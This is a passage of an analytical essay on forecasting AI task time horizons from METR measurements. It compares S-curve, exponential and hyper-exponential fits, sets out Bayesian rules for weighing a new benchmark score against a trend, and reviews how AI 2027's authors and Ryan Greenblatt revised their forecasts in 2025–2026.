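The choice of scale also affects how much each model influences the fitted curve. A 20% error is 24 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon but 0.8 minutes for one with a four-minute horizon. The first error is 30 times as large, so it counts 900 times as much in a least-squares fit on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally.

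The early models therefore have almost no effect on the fit. An S-curve with that inflection date, steep enough to match the models of 2025, gives GPT-2 a horizon of around a thousandth of a second. METR measured two seconds, which is about eleven doublings more. This error adds only about 0.001 square minutes to the sum of squared errors, so it barely affects which curve fits best. The curve mostly summarises the last year and a half of data, when horizons measured in hours rose roughly in a straight line.

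The curve also implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at its inflection point. Grok 4, released a month after the inflection date, had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes on the original tasks, so the curve's midpoint is around 100 minutes and its ceiling is roughly three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that ceiling, with a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR had published the result seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but the preprint's data do not include it. The result alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its confidence interval started below two hours.

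The next result was harder to reconcile with the S-curve. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR published its measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives as about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the curve's ceiling has to be adjusted before the two can be compared. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half on the new tasks, and the same increase would put the ceiling at about five and a half hours, 1.1 doublings below Opus 4.6. Barry's alternative analyses lower the model's horizon to between 7 and 9 hours, which is still above the ceiling. The bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly below it.

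By November, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues, more than two doublings above the converted ceiling. The task suite had changed again, but the choice of tasks alone is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. The S-curve was therefore wrong about where horizons were heading, though it may still have merit as a warning.

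Changing the plotted quantity can also make growth look faster than exponential. One proposal defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls below that of the people METR timed. As the two success curves become parallel, the point where they cross moves towards infinity. By this definition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, though the proposal's author warned against taking that number literally. If better-paid people had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would have been 36 minutes.

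### Growth that depends on new breakthroughs

Ge and colleagues have a better argument than the single S-curve. They treat AI progress as the product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. Their model has two, the base language model and the reasoning added to it:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. On this account, base models improved exponentially until scaling them became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. Fitting the model to METR's data gives an inflection point of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

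They also prove a general result about a simplified version that multiplies several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection, more slowly as one technology after another levels off, and hardly at all after the last. If three technologies each double performance every year, the product grows eightfold a year, then fourfold, then twofold, and then stops growing.

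The simplified version cannot produce an acceleration like the one Epoch AI found. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve only gets flatter. Multiplying S-curves adds their logarithms, so their product also only gets flatter. The fitted model can accelerate because reasoning's contribution starts partway through and can at first grow faster than the base model's. Matching the data therefore requires new technologies to arrive as growth from older ones slows.

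The fitted dates have not held up well. If reasoning was halfway to its ceiling in June 2026 and base models had already levelled off, horizons could double at most once more. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. At that pace, horizons would have doubled one and a half times since June. Either reasoning was much further from its ceiling than the fit implied, or something else was driving growth.

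Ge and colleagues argue that extending the exponential amounts to predicting further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning. They grant that this is a sensible extrapolation, since breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but nothing guarantees the next one. A curve fitted to past horizons cannot show whether it will come, because the curve contains no information about ideas that nobody has had yet.

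This concern is less serious when more technologies contribute to growth, which strengthens the case for trusting a smooth trend. Losing one of two equal contributors halves the pace, while losing one of ten lowers it by only 10%. Ge and colleagues accept that their two components could be divided further, into data, training methods and model design, but they lacked the information to do so. The concern also applies much more to forecasts for several years ahead than to forecasts for the next few months, when companies can still exploit methods they already have.

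### A one-time break or continuing acceleration

A shorter doubling time in recent data could come from a single switch to a faster exponential rate, from hyper-exponential growth, or from a one-time jump followed by growth at the old rate.

Suppose the best model now has a horizon of 20 hours, and the doubling time appears to have fallen from seven months to four over the past two years. The table gives the forecast horizon in hours under each interpretation. In the last row, the pace of growth keeps rising at the same rate.

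| Interpretation | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then 7-month doublings | 36 | 66 | 119 | 215 |
| Break, then 4-month doublings | 57 | 160 | 450 | 1,280 |
| Continuing acceleration | 61 | 220 | 960 | 5,300 |

A forecast that treats the change as a break and one that treats it as part of a continuing acceleration differ by only a tenth of a doubling after six months, far less than the error in any measured horizon. After two years, they differ by two doublings. Mistaking a jump for a break causes a larger error early on, because the jump and break forecasts are already two-thirds of a doubling apart after six months.

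Forecasters can easily mistake a single jump for part of the regular pace. If horizons doubled every seven months, with one extra doubling all at once in the middle of a two-year period, a straight line fitted to the whole period would give a doubling time of 4.9 months. A year after that period ended, a model exactly on the true path would fall a full doubling short of the forecast, and progress would seem to have slowed even though the regular pace had not changed. Epoch AI's separate lines avoid this by estimating the jump and the new slope independently.

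A single break in the trend can produce a steadily falling series of doubling times that looks like hyper-exponential growth. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt gave the doubling time as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the doubling time was 210 days until o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and 135 days afterwards, the average for 2024 would be 180 days, close to his figure. The 2024 average would then fall between the other two only because the year included both growth rates, not because growth was accelerating gradually.

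The doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months) in November 2026 is shorter again. In January, METR (2026) had given 131 days for models since 2023. Some of the difference may come from the new tasks and the different period. But METR also found, in its assessment of Anthropic, that progress there had roughly doubled in pace since October 2025. If that held across the industry, it would be a second break in the trend. A series of breaks every year or two would be nearly impossible to distinguish from smooth hyper-exponential growth. But to predict another break, a forecaster would need a reason to expect its cause to recur, such as a feedback loop in AI research.

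A forecaster can check whether growth is still accelerating by splitting the period since o1-preview in half and comparing the doubling times. If growth sped up once and then held steady, both halves should have the same doubling time. If it kept accelerating as in the table's last row, growth would be about 35% faster in the second half. If the forecaster used only three horizons, from the start, middle and end of the period, and each had an independent error of half a doubling, the comparison would be uncertain by nearly 40%. Including all the models in between would reduce that error, but METR changed its task suite twice during those two years, so the two halves were not measured in the same way.

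## How to weigh a trend forecast against a new result

Several curves fit past results about equally well, so forecasters have to use each new score to work out which one is right. The best-known warning against reading too much into a bad score is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a September 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser. He compared talk of an AI slowdown with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when politicians and journalists treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility even though case numbers were already growing exponentially. He argued that people make a similar mistake when they see an AI model make errors and conclude that AI will never do the job, or when they chat with two successive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped. Schrittwieser thought it would be extremely surprising if a trend that had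 held for years, across many kinds of work, suddenly ended.

Short conversations are a bad way to measure a time horizon, because few users would notice even a doubling. On METR's curve with a steepness of 0.6, a model whose horizon doubles from two hours to four goes from a 94% success rate on five-minute tasks to 97%.

The objection is that people can use this argument to defend the exponential forecast against any result. They can count a strong model as confirmation and dismiss a weak one as a blip that only short-sighted people take seriously. Covid cases did stop growing exponentially, as cases do in every epidemic, and someone who dismissed each early sign of the slowdown as noise would have been badly wrong.

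Schrittwieser's essay is less open to this objection because he gave dates. He expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark early, at about 12 hours by METR's measure. But he didn't say how low a score would have to be to count against the trend. To set that threshold, a forecaster has to estimate how capable the new model really is, and then how much its score should reduce confidence in the trend.

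### How able the new model is

Suppose the trend forecast for a new model is 3 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and the model scores 1.5 hours. The forecaster now has two imperfect estimates of the same quantity and should average them, with more weight on the more precise one. The share of the miss by which to move away from the trend forecast is

weight on the result = forecast variance / (forecast variance + noise variance)

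A variance is the square of a standard deviation, which is measured here in doublings. The forecast variance measures how far models' true abilities tend to be from the trend forecast, and the noise variance measures how far measured scores tend to be from true abilities. The formula is exact if the two errors are independent and both follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. It also treats all doublings as equal, which is reasonable here because the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends at about 30 minutes.

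The forecast variance in the example is 0.5², or 0.25. Thomas Kwa's note for METR (2026) suggests noise of about a factor of two in each direction. A factor of two is one doubling, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation is 0.51 and the variance 0.26. The weight on the result is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.26), or 0.49. The forecaster should lower the estimate by 0.49 doublings, from 3 hours to 2.1.

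| Noise at 95% | Weight on the result | Estimated horizon | 95% interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of two each way | 0.49 | 2.1 hours | 1.3 to 3.5 hours |
| Factor of four each way | 0.19 | 2.6 hours | 1.4 to 4.8 hours |

With the noisier test, the forecaster can attribute most of the miss to bad luck. But the result deserves zero weight only if the noise is infinite or the forecast is perfect, so even somebody who finds METR's graph as noisy as Witkin does should revise the forecast a little.

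The same weights apply when a result beats the forecast. If the model had scored 6 hours, the estimate with the less noisy test would be 4.2 hours. A forecaster who adjusts low scores toward the trend but takes high ones at face value isn't using the formula.

Running a second test helps more than arguing further about the first. If the model also scores one doubling below forecast on another benchmark with independent noise of the same size, the noise variance of the averaged results falls to 0.13, the weight on them rises to 0.66, and the estimate drops to 1.9 hours.

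### Whether the trend still holds

The estimate of 2.1 hours takes the trend for granted. To test the trend itself, the forecaster needs a rival hypothesis that predicted something else. Suppose a colleague had expected a slowdown and forecast 1.5 hours, with the same uncertainty. The Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. For two forecasts with equal uncertainty, it is

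Bayes factor = e^((d₁² − d₂²) / 2V)

d₁ is the result's distance from the trend forecast and d₂ is its distance from the rival forecast, both in doublings. V is the sum of the forecast variance and the noise variance. With d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and V = 0.51, the factor is about 2.7 in favour of the slowdown.

A forecaster who began with odds of 4:1 on the trend (80%) would divide them by the Bayes factor of 2.7 and end at 1.5:1 (60%). If the noise were a factor of four each way, the Bayes factor would be only 1.5 and the odds would fall to 2.7:1 (73%). A model that reaches half its predicted horizon is therefore moderate evidence of a slowdown if the test is good, but weak evidence if the test is this noisy.

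The two steps affect each other. If there is now a 40% chance that the slowdown is real, and the slowdown implies a horizon of 1.5 hours, the best estimate of the model's horizon falls from 2.1 hours to about 1.9 hours, the average of the two possibilities on a logarithmic scale.

The Bayes factor for a slowdown also depends on how precisely someone forecast it before the result. The colleague got a Bayes factor of 2.7 by naming 1.5 hours beforehand. A forecast of a slowdown of unknown size, with an extra standard deviation of one doubling, would get a Bayes factor of only about 1.5 from the same result, because it spreads its probability over many other scores. Someone who picks 1.5 hours after seeing the score should get no credit for precision.

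The same calculation can also give evidence against faster growth. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the hyper-exponential curve is 1.174 doublings above the exponential after 18 months. If a model released then exactly matches the exponential forecast, the result favours the exponential by e^(1.174²/1.02), or about 3.9 to 1. Someone who had given the two curves equal odds should now give the exponential a 79% probability. The commenter in tdo's GPT-5 thread who cited the model's 80% horizon as evidence against *AI 2027* was making this kind of argument about a record score.

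Kwa points out that in the AI Futures timelines model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, changing the parameter that sets how quickly doublings get easier can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Several misses in a row

Suppose the next two models also score one doubling below their forecasts. If all the errors were independent, the forecaster could multiply the Bayes factors from the three results and get about 19, which would turn odds of 4:1 in favor of the trend into nearly 5:1 against it.

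But all three forecasts come from the same line. If a lucky past score lifted that line by half a doubling, every later model will seem to fall short by that amount, even if the field is progressing steadily. To allow for this, the forecaster can average the misses before calculating the Bayes factor. Averaging three results reduces the noise variance from 0.26 to 0.087 but leaves the forecast variance at 0.25, so V is 0.337 and the Bayes factor is only 4.4.

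| Errors that the three results have in common | Bayes factor for the slowdown | Probability of the trend, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17% |
| Forecast error | 4.4 | 48% |
| Forecast error and half the noise variance | 3.3 | 55% |
| All errors | 2.7 | 60% |

If all the tests share the same forecast error, the Bayes factor can't exceed e², or about 7.4, however many results fall one doubling below the trend line. Further tests measure that gap more precisely, but they can't show whether the line was in the right place to begin with.

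When all the new models take the same flawed test, their results share its errors. Those errors affect the comparison with the trend only if they change the new models' scores more than the old ones', as a bad batch of very long tasks would. Errors common to all models shift the trend line along with the new results.

The pattern of the misses can distinguish a real slowdown from a trend line that is too high. Slower growth makes the gap widen over time, whereas a line that is half a doubling too high keeps it constant. Suppose the slowdown hypothesis predicted misses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 doublings, and the three models missed by exactly that much. The average miss is still one doubling, but the Bayes factor is now about 11.5, even allowing for a shared error in the line's height.

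### Where the starting odds come from

A forecaster who began with even odds instead of 4:1 would give the trend only a 27% probability after a single miss of one doubling. The starting odds matter even more when the evidence is weak. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four curves that fit equally well and concluded that the choice between them depends mainly on the forecaster's priors.

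In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default for people who don't trust any model of how AI progresses. Under this law, a process whose workings are unknown will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has held for T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, seven years before he wrote, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The odds are 4:1 that it lasts at least another 21 months.

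The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander counts from the last time a trend changed shape, and the AI trend seems to have steepened when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. By that count, the trend was a little over two years old in December 2026, and the chance of another change within two years is nearly one half. The chance of a slowdown is smaller, because the change could also be a further acceleration. But anyone who accepts that growth sped up in 2024 cannot also claim that the trend has held unchanged for seven years.

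One response is to doubt that anything changed in 2024. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, who works at METR, suspects that the apparent bend is due more to other causes than to reinforcement learning. METR's tasks may have come to resemble the tasks that companies train on, or the bend may be luck, since METR has only about 20 effective data points. joelbkr acknowledges that luck becomes a less plausible explanation as more results come in.

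joelbkr also describes how people come to trust straight lines. In his experience nobody argues them into it. They make their own guesses about AI, see the line do better, and eventually give in. That is a legitimate reason for high starting odds, because each time a sceptic forecast a levelling-off and the trend held, the sceptic's hypothesis lost by some Bayes factor. Alexander lists similar failures elsewhere. Forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, and the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out, while both trends carried on.

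But repeated failures by one group of forecasters share errors, as repeated misses from one trend line do, so they count for less than the same number of independent failures. Alexander also chose these cases because the trends held. His post includes the aircraft speed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. To get a fair base rate, one would need to choose many technologies without knowing how each turned out.

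### How forecast errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, came close to doing that. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved significantly. For each past date, they forecast later costs using only the previous five annual changes, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

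They modelled each technology as a random walk with drift. In logarithms, each year's cost is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The difference from an ordinary trend line is in what happens after a shock. With a fixed line, a bad year is a temporary departure and the next forecast returns to the line. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the bad year ended, so the lost ground stays lost unless a lucky year makes it up.

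This changes the forecast after a miss. In the first example, the estimate of the new model's horizon was 2.1 hours instead of 3. With seven-month doublings, a forecaster who expects the field to return to the old line predicts 6 hours seven months later. A forecaster who assumes a random walk predicts 4.3 hours, because growth continues at the old rate from the lower level. This second forecast carries forward only the part of the miss that is probably real rather than noise.

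Farmer and Lafond derived how uncertain such forecasts are. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes and looks τ steps ahead, then

forecast variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more the further ahead one looks. A forecaster who has to estimate K from a short record should widen the range a little more. Forecast errors for the 53 technologies grew with distance much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. To match the larger errors, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that shocks persist, so that a bad year tends to be followed by another below-average one. Their two estimates of this persistence differed widely, at 0.25 and 0.63 of the previous shock, so it is only a mild reason to expect a real shortfall to widen.

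The next table applies the simple formula to AI forecasts. It assumes half-year steps, ten past changes to estimate the growth rate, a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings for a six-month forecast, and noise of a factor of two in either direction. The last two columns show how strongly a result that exactly matches the exponential forecast counts against the hyper-exponential curve from the earlier example.

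| Months ahead | Standard deviation, in doublings | Weight on the result | Bayes factor if the standard deviation stayed at 0.5 | Bayes factor with growing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 1,200 | 11 |

An older forecast gives less reason to discount a new result. A forecaster who sees a low score two years after making a prediction should treat most of the miss as real. But old forecasts are also poor at ruling out rival curves, so the factor of 3.9 at 18 months shrinks to 1.8, and the factor of 1,200 at two years shrinks to 11.

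The standard deviation of 0.5 may be too small. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. Extending their two fitted relationships to something that doubles every seven months gives yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.8 or 1.3 doublings. That goes beyond the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a little over half each year, and costs may behave differently from time horizons. Forecasters would be safer using their own past misses. If those have typically been 0.8 doublings, their variance is 0.64. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.26 leaves a forecast variance of 0.38, so the weight on a new result is 0.59.

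On the whole, Farmer and Lafond's results support trusting trends. Trends sometimes broke, but not so often or so badly that forecasting became useless, and forecasts based on longer records were better. Over long periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though up to 11 years ahead the difference could have been chance. However, Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that had improved over the whole record, which would tend to exclude any whose progress stalled early, so their data probably make trends look somewhat more durable than they are.

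A forecast based on inputs instead of dates isn't necessarily more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production for 51 products and technologies. The two did about equally well, mainly because production usually grew exponentially too. When inputs grow smoothly, past data can hardly show whether progress depends on inputs or on time. The two forecasts diverge once the growth rate of inputs changes, so a low score deserves more weight if the growth of computing power has also slowed.

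### What spoils the sum

All these calculations assume that the forecaster chose the numbers honestly and compared like with like. One common mistake is to count only record-setting models. METR left some models out of its January 2026 update partly because they were far from the frontier at release and so unlikely to change the trend. That is sensible for measuring the frontier, but an ordinary model will fall below a line fitted to record-holders even if progress has not slowed.

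Luck also inflates record scores. If three companies release equally able models and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings, the highest of the three scores will on average be 0.43 doublings too high. The next model has to improve by that much to tie the record, so a smaller improvement may look like stagnation.

The opposite mistake is to leave out every model that fails to set a record. The chart then has no scores below the previous best, and a real slowdown appears only as a stretch with no new points, which is easy to overlook. Comparing the best score so far with the trend on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter, avoids both mistakes, though luck still inflates the best score.

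One company's weak release is also easy to over-interpret. The company may have made a bad bet on a training method, or may have wanted a cheaper model rather than a better one. If companies' releases differ from the general pace of the field with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, V rises by another 0.25, and the Bayes factor for a one-doubling miss falls from 2.7 to 1.9. A second weak model from the same company adds little evidence, because it probably shares a cause with the first. Weak models from three competing companies are much harder to attribute to individual companies' decisions.

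The most tempting mistake is to choose the noise estimate after seeing the score. In the first example, claiming that a test is noisy by a factor of four instead of two reduces the weight on the result from 0.49 to 0.19. Suppose a forecaster does this only for bad results, and good and bad results of one doubling are equally common. Each good result raises the estimate by 0.49 doublings and each bad one lowers it by 0.19, so the estimate rises by an average of 0.15 doublings per result. After seven results it is about one doubling too high, even though the results were on trend on average. A sceptic who does this only for good results will make the estimate too low by the same amount.

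Forecasters can usually find a good reason for such a choice. In the analysis for METR, Alexander Barry used only private tasks, corrected for errors in the human times and allowed for occasional random failures on easy tasks. Together, these adjustments put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 5 hours 9 minutes, 1.2 doublings below the headline figure. Each adjustment is defensible, and Barry published a range of alternatives and stressed their uncertainty. But a reader who wanted to defend or attack a trend could pick a figure from that range that moved the result by more than the one-doubling miss in the example.

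A forecaster can miss a slowdown by restarting the trend line from each disappointing model. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from seven months to fourteen. A forecaster who resets the starting point every six months but keeps the old growth rate will be only 0.43 doublings too high each time, and may dismiss each miss as noise. After two years, the original forecast would be 1.7 doublings too high. It makes sense to start the next forecast from the latest model, but the old forecasts should stay on record.

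### When to discount a low score

A forecaster can discount a low score if the noise was known to be large before the score came out, for instance from the intervals METR had published for similar models. The trend forecast should also be recent and have a good record, since otherwise it is the weaker of the two estimates. The miss has to be modest too. With V = 0.51, results vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings, so a score half a doubling below the forecast is routine, while one at least 1.4 doublings below should occur only about one time in 40 if the trend is sound.

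A forecaster who blames a low score on a specific fault, such as a broken set-up or a test too hard to separate models, should be able to say how fixing it would change the score. If a rerun with the fault fixed brings the score back to the forecast, the excuse is justified. If nobody reruns the test, or the rerun changes nothing, the low score should get its full weight. A fault that lowered the old scores as much as the new one can't explain why the new one fell below the trend.

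Most of these conditions are easier to meet if the forecaster writes the forecast down in advance. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends doing this for anything that grows exponentially, even in a private note, because people forget how badly they misjudged such growth. He wonders how much better the public debate about Covid would have been if politicians and commentators had done it routinely. For AI, the note should include the test, the set-up, the date, the trend forecast, at least one rival forecast, both standard deviations and the starting odds.

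A note for 2027 might read as follows. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured, one doubling every 3.6 months, the best public horizon will rise from 27 hours in November 2026 to 108 hours in late June 2027. If doublings slow to one every seven months, it will reach 55 hours. With a forecast standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and noise of a factor of two, a result must exceed 77 hours to favour the trend over the slowdown. A forecaster who starts with 4:1 odds in favour of the trend should move to even odds if the result is about 47 hours.

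If the noise is a factor of four each way, as it may well be for tasks that long, the result would have to be as low as about 21 hours to bring the forecaster to even odds on the trend. That is below the current record of 27 hours, so even a result showing no progress would leave the trend more likely than not. A forecaster who works this out in December can look for a better test before June.

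## How forecasters updated on results in 2025 and 2026

Two weak releases in early 2025 persuaded many people that AI progress was slowing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, came out in February, and many users found it expensive for a modest improvement. Meta's Llama 4 followed in April and fell short of expectations. Both seemed to show that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, was bringing smaller gains than before.

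GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 were weak tests of the trend in time horizons, because METR's line tracks the models that do best on long software tasks in each period, and neither was among them. OpenAI's o3 came out eleven days after Llama 4 and was clearly above the line, so anyone who had lowered their estimate of the trend because of Llama 4 would have had to raise it again.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

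*AI 2027* appeared in the same month. Its timelines model forecast when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's trend to the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for the gap between that benchmark and real engineering work.

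The time-horizon version gave a 45% probability to hyper-exponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. This rule makes a forecast rather insensitive to low scores. Suppose a superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of one working month (167 hours), the best model has 15 minutes, and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching the required horizon then takes 37.5 months with a constant doubling time and 25 months with a shrinking one. If a retest halves the best model's horizon, the exponential forecast slips by four months but the hyper-exponential one by only a month and a half, because the extra doubling comes at the end, when doublings are fast. A weak result can delay the hyper-exponential forecast by much only if it changes the estimated doubling time.

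In June 2025, a LessWrong user called titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that its hyper-exponential option had too little justification, that many other curves fitted METR's data, and that people should not base life decisions on a model with such weak support. When titotal ran the model backwards, it reproduced neither the horizons of earlier AI systems nor a plausible history of how much AI had sped up research.

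The forecasters agreed about the other curves and attributed the model's failure when run backwards largely to a bug. Fixing it alone made the model's median date nine months later. With Eli Lifland's settings, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

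The authors did not concede on hyper-exponential growth, and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. Fixing the bug made the hyper-exponential curve match past horizons much better and the exponential curve match them worse, but the authors admitted that this was luck, because they had not checked it before publishing. They also defended basing decisions partly on a flawed model, arguing that the alternative was intuition alone.

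The 27-month correction came before anyone outside OpenAI had tried GPT-5, which suggests that such forecasts can be far off because of mistakes in the forecasting model itself. Lifland had partly allowed for this by putting his own median at 2030 at publication, well after the model's, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. He later judged that 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

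### GPT-5 against the forecasts

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February with a horizon of 59 minutes. To judge whether GPT-5 was disappointing, one can project Claude's horizon forward five and a half months under each growth assumption. The last row shows the very fast progress that ryan_greenblatt had considered plausible.

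| Assumption | Forecast for GPT-5 | Result minus forecast, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1h41m | +0.4 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2h30m | −0.1 |
| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 2h33m | −0.2 |
| Very fast progress | 8h | −1.8 |

GPT-5's result was above the historical trend and almost exactly on the faster one. It could not show whether the faster exponential or the 10% rule was more accurate, because after less than six months the two forecasts differed by three minutes.

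Results on the 80% horizon matched *AI 2027* less well. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, only five more than the previous record listed in tdo's thread, while the scenario's line reached four hours by the end of the year. That line was steeper than the 10% rule implies. Starting from about 15 minutes in February with a four-month first doubling, the rule gives an hour and three quarters by the end of December. So the commenter who counted GPT-5 against the scenario was right about the line on the chart, but the result was much weaker evidence against hyper-exponential growth in general.

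Another commenter in the thread, Aaron Staley, compared the *AI 2027* scenario with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out. Matching the scenario required 85% by the end of August, but the best model had reached only 75%. Measured in logits, that was 45% of the required gain.

The chart's line was too high. At the end of 2025, the best 80% time horizon on METR's original tasks was 32 minutes, nearly three doublings short of four hours.

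### Greenblatt's revision

In an update published on August 20, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% at the beginning of the year to about 15%. For the start of 2033, he lowered it from 50% to about 45%. He thought timelines of under three years were roughly half as likely as before.

His main reason was that there had been no jump, even though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and several had finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He suspected that o3 had given progress a one-time boost and that growth since then was closer to the historical rate. The scores published by then fit this view. METR had put o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes (less than the 110 minutes in Kwa and colleagues' study), and the rise to GPT-5's score over 113 days implies a doubling time of 197 days.

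Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which would bring the 50% horizon to two working weeks around the start of 2028. At that pace, AI would take four years to reach an 80% horizon of one month, the point at which he thought it might start to speed up research substantially. Reaching that horizon by the start of 2028 would require doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He expected a long gap, probably more than a year, between that horizon and the full automation of research engineering.

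These dates are less certain than they look. If all of METR's horizons are wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated, and the doubling time is 170 days, the one-month milestone would come almost seven months earlier or later.

Greenblatt disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, about how likely hyper-exponential growth was to make doublings twice as fast on average before the one-month milestone. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%, and Greenblatt put it at 10% to 15%. Greenblatt thought people needed the full set of general skills only for tasks that take a few months, and he expected AI to reach the equivalent point later still.

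### Whether GPT-5 justified the revision

A forecaster who applies the weighting formula to the seven-month trend has no reason to be disappointed by GPT-5's result. With the same uncertainties as in the earlier example, the weight on the result is again 0.49, and the forecaster's estimate of GPT-5's true horizon rises from 1 hour 41 minutes to 1 hour 57 minutes.

Greenblatt, by contrast, had given real weight to a year of very fast progress, which he illustrated with a figure of eight hours. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of that. If the fast hypothesis had predicted eight hours as precisely as the trend predicted 1 hour 41 minutes, the Bayes factor in favour of the trend would be about 20. But eight hours was only an illustration, and if the fast hypothesis has a standard deviation of one doubling instead of half a doubling, the factor falls to about 5.

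Suppose he had given a very fast year a 20% chance at the start of 2025, with a 65% chance of full automation by 2029 if it happened and 15% if it did not. (These numbers are invented, but they combine to give his 25%.) A Bayes factor of 20 against a very fast year lowers the chance of automation by 2029 to about 16%, and a factor of 5 lowers it to about 17%, both close to his figure of 15%. His update was sound even without a slowdown, because a forecaster who gave some chance to a jump should lower his forecast when progress only stays on trend.

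A reader objected that Greenblatt was making too much of one model, GPT-5, because OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors, or one that would not alarm the public. This is a fair point about GPT-5. Allowing for differences between companies reduces the factor of 20 to about 8. But Greenblatt's argument also covered the rest of the year, during which no other company had produced an eight-hour model either.

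His forecast of the pace has held up less well than his reasoning. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks around May 2027, about eight months earlier than he expected. Some causes of the faster pace, such as how much AI now helps at Anthropic, were not visible in August 2025.

### Delays at the *AI 2027* group, and Claude Opus 4.5

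Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also moved their dates back in the second half of 2025. By the end of December, using a rebuilt model, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. This milestone is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the scenario.

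Much of this delay came from fixing the forecasting model, which was justified regardless of the next test result. Some of it was a response to evaluation scores. According to a LessWrong commenter, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, Kokotajlo noted that the seven-month doubling time had probably returned.

Claude Opus 4.5 arrived within days, and in December METR put its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's. The tasks matter more here than the models, though many people took the result as proof that growth had sped up again after a weak summer. The table shows the leading models' horizons on METR's original suite and on the one it introduced in January 2026.

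| Model | Released | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
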